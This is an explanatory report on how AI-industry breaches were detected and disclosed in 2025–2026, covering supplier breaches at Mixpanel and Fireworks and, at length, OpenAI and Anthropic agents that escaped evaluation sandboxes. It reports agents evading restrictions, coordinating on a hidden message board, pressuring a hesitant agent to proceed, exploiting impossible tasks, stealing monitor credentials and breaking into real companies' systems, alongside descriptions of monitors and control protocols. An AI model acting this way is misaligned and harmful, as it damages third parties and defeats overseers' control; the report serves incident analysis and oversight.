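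In August 2026, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. In early November it announced another internal "security sprint", this time with Cathedral Systems, the start-up that had just broken into Anthropic (Mediafax, 2026). OpenAI also more than quadrupled its rewards for reports of critical flaws, with up to $172,000 for exceptional findings. It made the announcement after Reuters had asked for comment on the staff warnings.

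### Mixpanel: from supplier to developer to customer

In November 2025 attackers broke into Mixpanel, an analytics company, and exported data about some of OpenAI's users. OpenAI used Mixpanel to study how people used the website for its API, which lets other companies' software call OpenAI's models.

1. On 8 November Mixpanel detected an attack that had begun with a phishing text message, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025).
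2. On 9 November, by OpenAI's account, Mixpanel became aware that an attacker had exported a dataset. Knutsson, in *Third-party breach exposes ChatGPT account details*, puts the export itself on that day, which would mean that Mixpanel had its first sign of trouble before it lost the data.
3. On a date that OpenAI does not give, Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating.
4. On 25 November Mixpanel sent OpenAI the affected dataset.
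5. On 26 November OpenAI published a notice and was contacting affected users and organisations directly.

The data stolen from Mixpanel included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details, and user and organisation IDs. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) states that the attackers obtained no passwords, API keys, payment details or chats. OpenAI therefore did not ask users to replace their keys, but it warned them to expect convincing phishing messages.

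Critics saw more than two weeks of silence, but sources disagree about when Mixpanel first told OpenAI about the attack. Knutsson writes that it did so only on 25 November, whereas SiliconANGLE reports that it did so shortly after discovering the attack. OpenAI's own wording also separates the first message from the delivery of the data. If the first message came on 10 November and mentioned OpenAI's data, OpenAI had about two weeks in which it could have warned users. If Mixpanel said only that it was investigating something, OpenAI had little to tell them. The date of the first message could also determine when the GDPR's 72-hour limit began.

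OpenAI could not identify the affected people until it had the dataset, but it could have issued a general warning without their names. Advice to watch for phishing does recipients little harm, even if it turns out to be unnecessary. Knutsson points out that a fake billing alert is much harder to dismiss when it quotes a company's real organisation ID, so an early warning would have been useful. But if a company emails every customer whenever a supplier starts an investigation, customers will soon stop reading its warnings.

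OpenAI also corrected its published notice, which had first described the affected people as API users. On 19 December it added that they included some ChatGPT users who had submitted help tickets or logged in to the API website. It says it had identified and notified all of these users in the original round, but has not said how many there were. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, began wider security reviews of its suppliers and raised its requirements for them. It did not discuss whether an analytics company had needed users' names and email addresses in the first place.

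### Fireworks AI, Notion and Cursor

Fireworks AI runs AI models on its own and rented machines for more than 10,000 customers. Intruders got in twice in October 2026, by different routes.

Fireworks discovered the early-October breach on 6 October. Someone had used internal Fireworks credentials to read stored settings in a limited number of customer accounts. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that Fireworks said in its first bulletin that it had found no evidence of access to models, training data or queries. On 9 November, after an investigation with the security firm Palo Alto Networks, Fireworks revised this to say that the intruders had reached account and billing information and, in some accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of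 Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Secrets here are passwords and keys that give access to other systems. Fireworks attributes this breach to a criminal group and has notified law enforcement.

The late-October breach began at a supplier, a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. Attackers hit the provider on 23 October and used it to reach those machines on 24 October (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Inc. Russia reports that Fireworks noticed suspicious activity the same day. The notice of 9 November also covered this breach, which exposed datasets, invoices and payment history. Claims Journal cites one person who said the attackers took tens of thousands of files.

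Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, had used Fireworks to classify questions people asked its AI assistant. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026) gives the timeline. On the evening of 2 November, Fireworks told its partners about the breach, which then seemed to involve only synthetic test data. Notion cut the connection the next morning and deleted its files from Fireworks' systems. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that the attackers might have taken real customer records. Notion had a confirmed list of the affected data on 8 November and began telling customers on 9 November, 16 days after the attackers reached Fireworks.

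*Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the stolen material consisted of chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, and that most of the transcripts could not be traced to anyone. This protects users but makes it harder for Notion to work out whom to warn. The transcripts still contained whatever people had typed, including any passwords. Notion therefore told affected customers to change any credentials they might have shared with the assistant, since a password still works after the chat containing it is deleted.

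Attackers stole an access key that Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools owned by SpaceX, had given Fireworks. They used it to copy records of users' coding sessions from storage that Cursor shared with Fireworks. Some of those records contained credentials that gave the attackers access to other Cursor tools, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (2026). On 29 October the attackers placed a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's online marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours and reached up to 5,000 users. The extension tried to give the attackers remote access to users' computers, but a key step would have failed on most machines, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*.

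Cursor removed the extension that day and disclosed it on 30 October. CNA's report of that notice doesn't mention Fireworks, which Cursor named as the origin in a later, fuller account. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, writes that this account followed weeks of investigation, so Cursor may have wanted to be certain before blaming a supplier. But according to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, Cursor's monitoring caught the unusual activity, and Cursor revoked the Fireworks key, before the attackers used another stolen credential on the marketplace. If that is right, Cursor already had a clue on 30 October that every other Fireworks customer would have wanted to know about. Notion heard from Fireworks three days after Cursor's disclosure.

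Inc. Russia reports that Uber, which was also a Fireworks customer, is notifying nearly 150,000 drivers that their names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers were stolen. Those drivers had probably never heard of Fireworks or its cloud provider.

| Breach | Start | Detection | Notice to affected parties | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI forum | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | None outside the company; staff and board in April 2023 | July 2024, by the press |
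| Mixpanel | 8 or 9 November 2025 | 8 or 9 November | OpenAI: first message undated, dataset on 25 November; users from about 26 November | 26 November |
| Fireworks, early October | Unknown | 6 October 2026 | First notices undated; wider findings on 9 November | Early October |
| Fireworks, late October | 23 October at the cloud provider, 24 October at Fireworks | 24 October | Notion on 2 November; Notion's customers from 9 November | 9 November |
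| Cursor marketplace | 29 October 2026 | 29 October | 30 October | 30 October |

### How much a notice depends on the supplier's logs

Cursor could investigate the breach itself because the stolen key opened storage and tools that it controlled, where its monitoring could detect unusual activity. The intruders never entered Notion's systems, so Notion could not tell from its own logs what they had copied. It had to rely on Fireworks, whose estimate changed from test data to possible customer records in four days. In the meantime, Notion had deleted its files from Fireworks, which was sensible containment but could have destroyed the only record of what the intruders had seen. Enough evidence survived to produce a confirmed list by 8 November.

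When a company reports "no evidence" of access, it may have complete logs that show none, or the logs may be missing or not yet fully read. Customers could not tell from Fireworks' first bulletin, in early October, which of these was true, and for some of them the reassurance turned out to be wrong. Customers would have been safer replacing every key stored at Fireworks that month, without waiting for the investigation.

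Wiz, a cloud security company, has some evidence of how much such a delay can cost. Infobae describes two companies that Wiz followed after thieves stole their AI access keys from one of the platforms breached that autumn. In both cases someone tested the key within 30 minutes of the theft. In one case heavy use began on the fourth day, with about 800,000 calls to AI models in 30 hours. In the other it began after seven days, with about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours. Wiz estimates the combined cost at more than $100,000 at list prices. A notice within three days would have let both companies cancel their keys in time to prevent almost all of the damage. Fireworks first messaged Notion nine days after its late-October breach, and a notice that late would not have helped either company. Two cases are thin evidence, and Wiz sells protection against such attacks. But Greig reports that Mandiant,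 Google's incident response firm, has seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day.

### Other suppliers

Fireworks was one of many platforms affected. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) lists nine that disclosed incidents in October 2026, and Wiz, where Read and McCarthy work, had counted at least 14 by early November. Wiz found no common flaw and too little evidence to blame one group for all the incidents. Most of these platforms serve companies that build products on AI models, not the developers of the most advanced models, but they often store keys to those developers' services.

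A breached company sometimes has to notify the model developer as well as its own customers. Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) reports that attackers hit OpenCode, a coding tool that stores users' keys for several AI services, on 16 October. The company told affected users the next day and also contacted OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A model developer can watch for unusual use of the stolen keys or block them, even if the user misses the notice. OpenCode has not disclosed how the attackers got in.

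Some suppliers avoided depending on their logs by warning everyone who might be affected. When Braintrust, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems, disclosed a breach in May 2026, it had found one affected customer and three more with suspicious spikes in use. It informed every customer administrator who had stored keys with it, SecurityWeek reports. Northflank, a hosting platform, learned of its breach from Wiz on 30 October and asked customers to assume that the intruders had every stored setting. Broad notices make some people replace keys that nobody stole, but that is a small burden compared with the bills described above. They also avoid the problem with Fireworks' first bulletin, which turned out to be too narrow.

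The hosting company Vercel (2026) traced its own breach that April to an AI tool that an employee used. While investigating, it also found other compromised customer accounts whose compromise did not appear to involve its systems. Few of the owners could have discovered this themselves, and Vercel told them what to do.

Suppliers differ in how much they explain after a breach. LiteLLM, which makes a widely used software package for connecting programs to AI models, published a review that traced its 2026 compromise to a security scanner in its software release process. LiteLLM also blamed its own choices, including running all the steps of that process in a shared environment and storing permanent release credentials where every step could reach them. Other developers can check for both problems. The incident at Brev, an Nvidia platform, ran from 4 to 20 October. Read and McCarthy noted on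 2 November that neither Brev nor the software platform Trigger.dev had shared technical traces of the attackers. Without those traces, customers don't know what to look for in their own logs.

Disclosing a breach can hurt a small supplier. Zeabur, a hosting platform that published a full report on its incident, announced that it was closing down as a result. Another company in its position may decide to say nothing, and Wiz cannot count breaches that suppliers hide or never notice. Wiz also left out a reported attack on RunPod, which rents out computing power for AI, because nobody had confirmed the social media reports.

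## OpenAI's own report on the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, during a test of hacking skill, OpenAI's own agents got around the restrictions on their evaluation environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. On 26 August OpenAI published a 38-page technical report on the incident, the fullest example so far of an AI developer reviewing its own response. The report ends with a table that gives the times of events to the minute, so readers can work out how long most steps took. OpenAI also acknowledges that staff saw warning signs more than six weeks before the intrusion.

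### From the first sighting to the public statements

OpenAI ran an internal copy of Artifactory, a program made by JFrog, to supply agents with software packages during training and testing. On 12 May an agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found the note and added their own, and by 26 May some had also used Artifactory to reach the internet. Around that date an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and agents going online without permission.

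On 27 June a security monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, the hacking test, and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

Late on 4 July the agents overloaded Artifactory, and it went down. The next day responders found an administrator account that no employee had authorised, and OpenAI opened a security incident. The responders took the service offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weak points they knew about. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

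The intrusion into Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer, to find out whether the attacker had taken any of OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) puts this contact on 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference in early August. Time zones may explain the difference.

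At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert, this time about unusual requests involving Artifactory's accounts. By then agents were attacking OpenAI's own network, and nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in its own response to the intrusion. Its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

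OpenAI's security team had found an attack on OpenAI's own network, and needed Hugging Face's answer to connect it to the Hugging Face intrusion. Most readers of OpenAI's first public statement, on 21 July, would have concluded that the team had found the Hugging Face intrusion. In *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, OpenAI (2026) described the attack on Hugging Face and then wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally".

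An update on 28 July added that during the incident the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They relayed their traffic through one account, used another for storage, and only read data in the remaining two. OpenAI also mentioned "a few accounts accessed as part of other evaluations". It promised to notify the services' owners directly but did not name them. One became public the same day, when the cloud company Modal confirmed that agents had used a customer's unprotected application, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

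### Eight days or 55

OpenAI took about eight days to detect the intrusion, or 55 days to tell Hugging Face that something was wrong, depending on the start and end dates used.

The shorter count runs from 04:38 UTC on 11 July, when the agents first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face production server, to the alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. The detection lag for the Hugging Face break-in was therefore 8 days, 7 hours and 25 minutes. This is a fair measure of OpenAI's monitoring, because nobody can detect a break-in before it happens. If anything, it slightly understates the delay, since the alert concerned OpenAI's own network. Evidence about Hugging Face turned up only on 20 July, about nine days after the agents first obtained data.

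The longer count is about 55 days, from around 26 May, when the internal team saw agents online without permission, to 20 July, when OpenAI told Hugging Face. The July break-in happened more than six weeks into this period, so the count isn't a notification lag for it. But the internal team had already detected a breach of OpenAI's own restrictions in May.

OpenAI might also have been able to warn Hugging Face in May. On 26 May agents found six Hugging Face users' access tokens, which work like passwords, exposed on the public internet. The agents used the tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face and then a small relay program there. OpenAI has no evidence that this is connected to the July intrusion and attributes it to an unrelated research workload. The activity was still unauthorised, and a warning in May would have let Hugging Face cancel the six tokens. OpenAI doesn't say whether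 the internal team saw this particular activity.

| From | To | Interval | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| First disclosure of Hugging Face's internal data, 11 July | OpenAI's monitoring alert, 19 July | 8 days 7 hours | How long OpenAI's monitoring missed the break-in |
| Monitoring alert, 19 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face, 20 July | About 1 day | How quickly OpenAI made contact once it was investigating |
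| First disclosure, 11 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face, 20 July | 9 days | How long Hugging Face waited for an explanation |
| OpenAI opens an incident over Artifactory, 5 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face, 20 July | 15 days | Time since OpenAI's leaders knew that agents had taken over an internal service |
| On-call staff let the test continue, 27 June | OpenAI tells Hugging Face, 20 July | 23 days | Time since responders knew about the message board |
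| Internal team sees agents online, about 26 May | OpenAI tells Hugging Face, 20 July | 55 days | Time since anyone at OpenAI knew that agents were getting out |

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, gives another count of roughly ten days from the intrusion to OpenAI's confirmation. That matches the date of the public statement, which came a day after the private contact.

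The notification lag was one day only if 19 July counts as the moment of detection. The short lag is also little evidence that the alert helped Hugging Face, which had stopped the agents itself six days earlier. A warning before 11 July would have been far more useful. At 09:41 UTC on 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed, and shared them on the message board. The first internal data left Hugging Face about 19 hours later. The message board was on OpenAI's own server, so if anyone at the company had been reading it, a single call might have got the credentials cancelled in time.

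### Why the warnings did not reach the right people

OpenAI concludes that the people in charge on 5 July lacked information that colleagues already had. The existence of the message board, and the significance of agents communicating through it, "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time". OpenAI's companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), presents this alongside the internal team's observation in May.

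In May, researchers could have seen something odd and not told the security staff, since OpenAI does not identify the internal team. That can't explain what happened in June, because the people who investigated on 27 June were responding to a security alert. They worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but eight days later the leaders handling a security incident in the same service did not know this. OpenAI does not explain why the information did not reach those leaders.

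The decision to let the test continue may have seemed reasonable to the staff on call. Models in ExploitGym have to break into software, so scanning a network can look like part of the task. Security teams normally check whether activity is hostile, and this activity came from the company's own test. In June, OpenAI had no clear rule on who should judge the separate question of whether the agents were staying inside the test. OpenAI's report says more generally that agents' behaviour can take new forms that do not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

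On 5 July the leaders knew that a service was compromised but not that the message board existed, so they fixed only the service. Rebuilding Artifactory erased the board as a side effect. If they had known that agents in separate runs were cooperating, they would have had reason to ask whether the models would do so again. While the first board and the internet access were available, OpenAI trained the internal research model that drove the Hugging Face intrusion. That model's agents set up a new board within about a day of the restart.

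On 17 July, OpenAI had another chance to find out whether its agents were involved. Hugging Face had just announced an attack by an autonomous AI agent, and OpenAI was running hacking agents of its own. OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether its data was safe. The announcement could equally have described an attack by a criminal group, so OpenAI had no proof that it was responsible. But a developer that tests hacking agents can search its own network logs for the victim's name, which takes little effort compared with what it might reveal.

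OpenAI also reviewed records of millions of model runs to find out why the agents behaved as they did. It found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools failed, and that this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. Impossible tasks also contributed. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. These findings matter for incident response because OpenAI already held training records that showed signs of this behaviour, and repairing one service on 5 July could not change what the models had learned.

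OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. That description is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own dates. Agents with impossible tasks were already leaving each other notes on 12 May and continued until the board went down on 4 July, by which time two groups of staff had seen them doing it.

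OpenAI concludes that, with hindsight, some of these early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". California's attorney general goes further in a later lawsuit, arguing that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knowingly ran dangerous models without adequate supervision, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*.

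### Stopping the agents

OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July. In the meantime, the agents did some of their worst damage to OpenAI itself. At 14:43 UTC, 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. An hour and a quarter later, they gained full control of a machine in OpenAI's cloud network.

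OpenAI's response then became much broader than the one two weeks earlier. In the first hours of 20 July, responders terminated six groups of containers that the models had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. They blocked ExploitGym from running and cut off outbound network access for this kind of research workload, then removed Artifactory from that environment. They also began rebuilding the compromised cluster, including its database and storage. OpenAI had resumed hacking tests within two days at the beginning of July, but this time it kept ExploitGym disabled and did not automatically allow even lower-risk hacking tests to restart.

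It took longer to find every copy of the models involved. Staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all workloads using that family of internal models. On 25 July OpenAI stopped training and using the main research model and models derived from it. On 28 July it announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access. The next day staff shut down another version from the same family, which they had missed because it carried little traffic. That version may have done no harm, but for nine days after the link to Hugging Face was identified, OpenAI did not have a complete list of where these models were running. Its plan includes a tool for finding and halting evaluations across the company, which was still in development in August.

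### The new response protocol

OpenAI is adding a protocol to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan to cover misaligned behaviour, its term for unauthorised agent activity of this kind. Each of the protocol's four parts corresponds to something that went wrong between May and July.

The protocol starts with escalation triggers, which are behaviours that staff must report, graded by severity. OpenAI's examples are attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs, and getting around another organisation's security controls. The internal team saw the first two in May. With such a list, the team would not have had to decide for itself whether an odd message in a package store was worth reporting.

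An escalation path is the route a report takes from an automated monitor, or an employee who notices something, to the people who assess it. Elsewhere in its plan, OpenAI gives more exact rules for escalation. Its monitors of models' written reasoning are supposed to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page.

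The pause rule is probably the most important change. On 27 June staff could let a test continue even though they had confirmed that the agents were misusing an internal service. The new rule would have required them to pause it, because a test can continue only if staff have proof of a false alarm. On 19 July, even if the notification and the decision had each taken the full 30 minutes, the pause would have come around 13:03 UTC, well before the agents read the 956 secrets. This assumes that the teams would have classed the alert as one the rule covers, and OpenAI has not published its severity levels.

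Response ownership specifies which teams must take part. The agents' conduct was both a security and a training problem, because they broke into machines and the models had learned to do it. OpenAI expects incidents like this to need people from alignment, safety, security and post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. Requiring all of them to take part makes it less likely that one team will repair a server without learning what another team knows about why it failed.

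Decision rights establish who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, impose other containment measures and approve the return to normal operation. They also cover "coordinating affected-party notifications where appropriate". The on-call staff decided on 27 June that the test could go on, and someone approved the restart of 7 July without knowing about the message board. Assigning such decisions to named people should make them harder to take casually. The protocol is vaguer about notification. OpenAI sets a 30-minute limit for pausing an experiment but no deadline for telling an affected third party, and "where appropriate" lets the company decide whether to tell it at all.

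Most of this was still a plan in August. OpenAI lists the protocol under "Changes made", but writes that it "will" define ownership and "is developing" the triggers. The monitoring was further along. OpenAI claimed in August that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that by the end of October, OpenAI had replayed the recorded activity through an expanded version of the system. In that replay, the system alerted the team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

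A replay is a fairly easy test, because OpenAI had already studied the incident and improved its monitors' ability to recognise such behaviour. The alert would probably also have come too late for one victim, the Modal customer, because agents ran code in its application at 08:30 UTC on 9 July, about 44 hours before Hugging Face disclosed any data. A real incident in September is better evidence. A configuration error let a model reach the live internet during training. OpenAI's system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. This is a large improvement on the eight days in July, though the figures are OpenAI's own and cover one case. Neither result shows how people would handle an ambiguous alert about a test that is supposed to involve hacking, which is where the response failed in June.

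### What outsiders asked for and what OpenAI published

The report came after weeks of pressure. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now heads a research centre at Georgetown University. Toner wanted "far more details" so that others could learn from the case, and more visibility into how AI companies use their models internally. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, asked for a detailed transcript. He wanted to know whether the top-level agent had known about the hacking and how it had justified its behaviour. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research posted 13 points to investigate, including whether the two models had colluded.

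OpenAI replied on 24 July that it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report once that was complete, but it gave no date. A day earlier its president, Greg Brockman, had told journalists that the company was still trying to understand everything that had happened. On 25 July Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wrote that he had met OpenAI executives and asked them to release the details for others in the industry to study. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he also asked for $100 million of computing power for cyber defence.

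OpenAI's update of 28 July did not satisfy its critics. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, compared it with the 23 pages that Hugging Face had just published, and noted that OpenAI had still not said when it realised its models were responsible. OpenAI answered that question in its technical report a month later, 33 days after its promise.

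Some of the usual reasons for waiting applied, and investigators also had a huge number of agent records to read. None of this explains why OpenAI didn't publish the dates of the earlier warnings sooner, if it knew them. Willison's timeline of the Black Hat talk includes the first message board and the agents' internet access in May, but not the internal team's observation or the alert of 27 June. People who followed that talk would have learned what the agents did that spring, but not that staff had seen it. When the full report came out, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* led with the missed warnings.

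Schulman got part of what he asked for. The technical report contains almost none of the models' reasoning, but OpenAI's companion post quotes short passages. In one case, an agent reasoned that its instructions covered the test's target but not harming Hugging Face's real systems, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. These passages show how agents influenced each other, but OpenAI chose them, and researchers would need the full transcripts to test its explanation.

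The report's largest omission is the role of OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI limits the report to technical lessons and writes that it is separately reviewing how it responds to incidents in training and testing. Readers therefore don't learn whom the internal team told in May, why the on-call staff thought the test could continue, or who approved the restart on 7 July. OpenAI also doesn't mention the two employees' emails to executives about monitoring, which became public a month later. NIST's guidance calls for identifying underlying causes, which OpenAI did for the models' training. For its staff, it reported that information had not reached the leaders but didn't explain why. Another developer would most need that explanation to avoid the same mistake.

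Much of the account also depends on OpenAI's word. The security firm CrowdStrike validated key findings, but OpenAI hired it to assist the company's outside lawyers, an arrangement that can help a company keep the details confidential. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) reports that OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, which reviewed the agents' behaviour, examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. That period excludes the May observation and the response of 19 and 20 July. The exchange of 20 July is the best supported part of that response, because Hugging Face took part in it and could contradict OpenAI's version.

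The report also gives little detail about the smaller victims. It describes two of the four accounts that OpenAI announced on 28 July: the Modal customer's application and an account on a storage service that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". It doesn't discuss the two accounts that the models only read, or the few that models entered during other evaluations. OpenAI gives dates on which it contacted Hugging Face and JFrog, but none for the holders of any of these accounts, so outsiders can't calculate how long they waited for a warning or check that each of them received one.

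## Searching old logs for incidents nobody noticed

After OpenAI admitted on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it and Anthropic both searched old training and testing records for other intrusions that staff had missed. Both companies' first public accounts were incomplete, partly because the early searches were narrow and partly because OpenAI changed what it counted as an incident.

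### Anthropic's first search

On Thursday 23 July, Anthropic began searching transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did during a test run, for cases where one of its Claude models might have reached the internet from an evaluation environment that should have been sealed off. Staff found suspicious transcripts the same day, and Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests. By Friday it had identified three intrusions. On Monday 27 July it notified the three affected organisations and Irregular, the testing firm whose environments the models had been using. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, reporting that it had reviewed 141,006 runs.

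Six of those runs, about one in 23,500, had led to a break-in. In each, the model's task was to break into a fictional company's machine. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

The earliest of the three intrusions dated from April, so detection took up to about three months. Notification took another three days, including a weekend. Two of the organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic called, and on 30 July Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

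Anthropic described the review as proactive. In a letter to the company, US Rep. Casar's office objected that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the intrusions, since the review began two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The dates support the objection, because Anthropic had held the records since the spring and staff found all three cases in about a day once they looked.

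### A fourth intrusion, from January

In August, while assembling transcripts for METR's planned independent investigation of the intrusions, Anthropic staff found a set of runs with internet access that the July search had missed. One of them contained a fourth intrusion, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, three months before the earliest case Anthropic had reported. The company disclosed this on 9 September.

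Anthropic attributes the omission to the volume of transcripts and its wish to disclose quickly. It had relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent picks out files that look relevant. This is much faster than checking every file, but the agent can miss a whole group of files without anyone realising. Anthropic does not say why the agent missed this one. The list of 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet was therefore incomplete.

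Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many. They included all those from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, many from tests unrelated to hacking, and records of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four intrusions and no others "of similar or worse severity".

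The wider search found all four known cases again, which is reassuring, but Anthropic designed it after studying those cases, so it may be less likely to find an intrusion that looks different.

| Model | Runs | What happened | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into third parties' systems in January after it was unable to abort its task | 9 September |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records | 30 July |
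| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | 30 July |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into one company's application and stopped when it recognised that the target was real | 30 July |

The January intrusion went undetected for six to about eight months, at least twice as long as the April one. Anthropic says it has notified all the affected parties but does not say when, so how long notification took is unknown.

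The account of the first three cases also changed. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 had taken credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. The September account adds that the model deleted records. In its July post, Anthropic didn't say who owned the other 14 systems that ran the malicious package, or whether anyone had contacted the owners, although it had informed the public registry that hosted the package.

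In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. By September, it had concluded that the models were biased towards explaining away evidence that their targets were real, and that they were reckless in pursuing their tasks. It writes that it should not have relied on what Claude wrote to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. It again cites the pressure to disclose in time.

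Anthropic was right to send the notices quickly. If it had waited for the complete search, the first three organisations would have heard in September instead of July. The need for speed is a weaker excuse for the claims about the models' beliefs, which Anthropic could have left out. It had written in July that the post reflected its current understanding and would be updated, so readers had some warning.

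### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August 2026, before it disclosed the fourth intrusion. In April it had started a company-wide effort to improve security and had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic admits that this work neglected its evaluations, especially those run with outside firms. Staff monitored some high-risk tests live, but Anthropic generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts.

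Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. Three of the four intrusions were each confined to a single run. Anthropic doesn't give the size of its sample, but if it had reviewed one transcript in ten at random, each of those runs would have had a 10% chance of being included.

The main change is a classifier, a program that checks each action before the model can carry it out. When a model tries to probe or escape its test environment, or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal hacking tests into more strongly isolated environments and extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents. It paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks while it built a similar classifier for training.

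It paused hacking tests by outside firms too, and restarted them with a set of practices that every firm testing its unreleased models with reduced safeguards has to accept:

- Test environments have no internet access by default, and staff verify this before every evaluation.
- Before testing begins, the firm has the model try to escape, under close human supervision.
- The firm checks that each task can actually be solved, because models often look for other routes when it can't.
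- Prompts state what is in and out of scope as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), not as claims about the environment, which may be false.
- A monitor follows each run, and alerts a person and ends the run if the model leaves the permitted scope.

Checking the connection before every test would probably have prevented all four intrusions, since they all involved an open connection. Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But these measures are for prevention and detection, and none of them sets a deadline for telling an affected organisation or commits Anthropic to search its old records at regular intervals.

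### The German-language wiki

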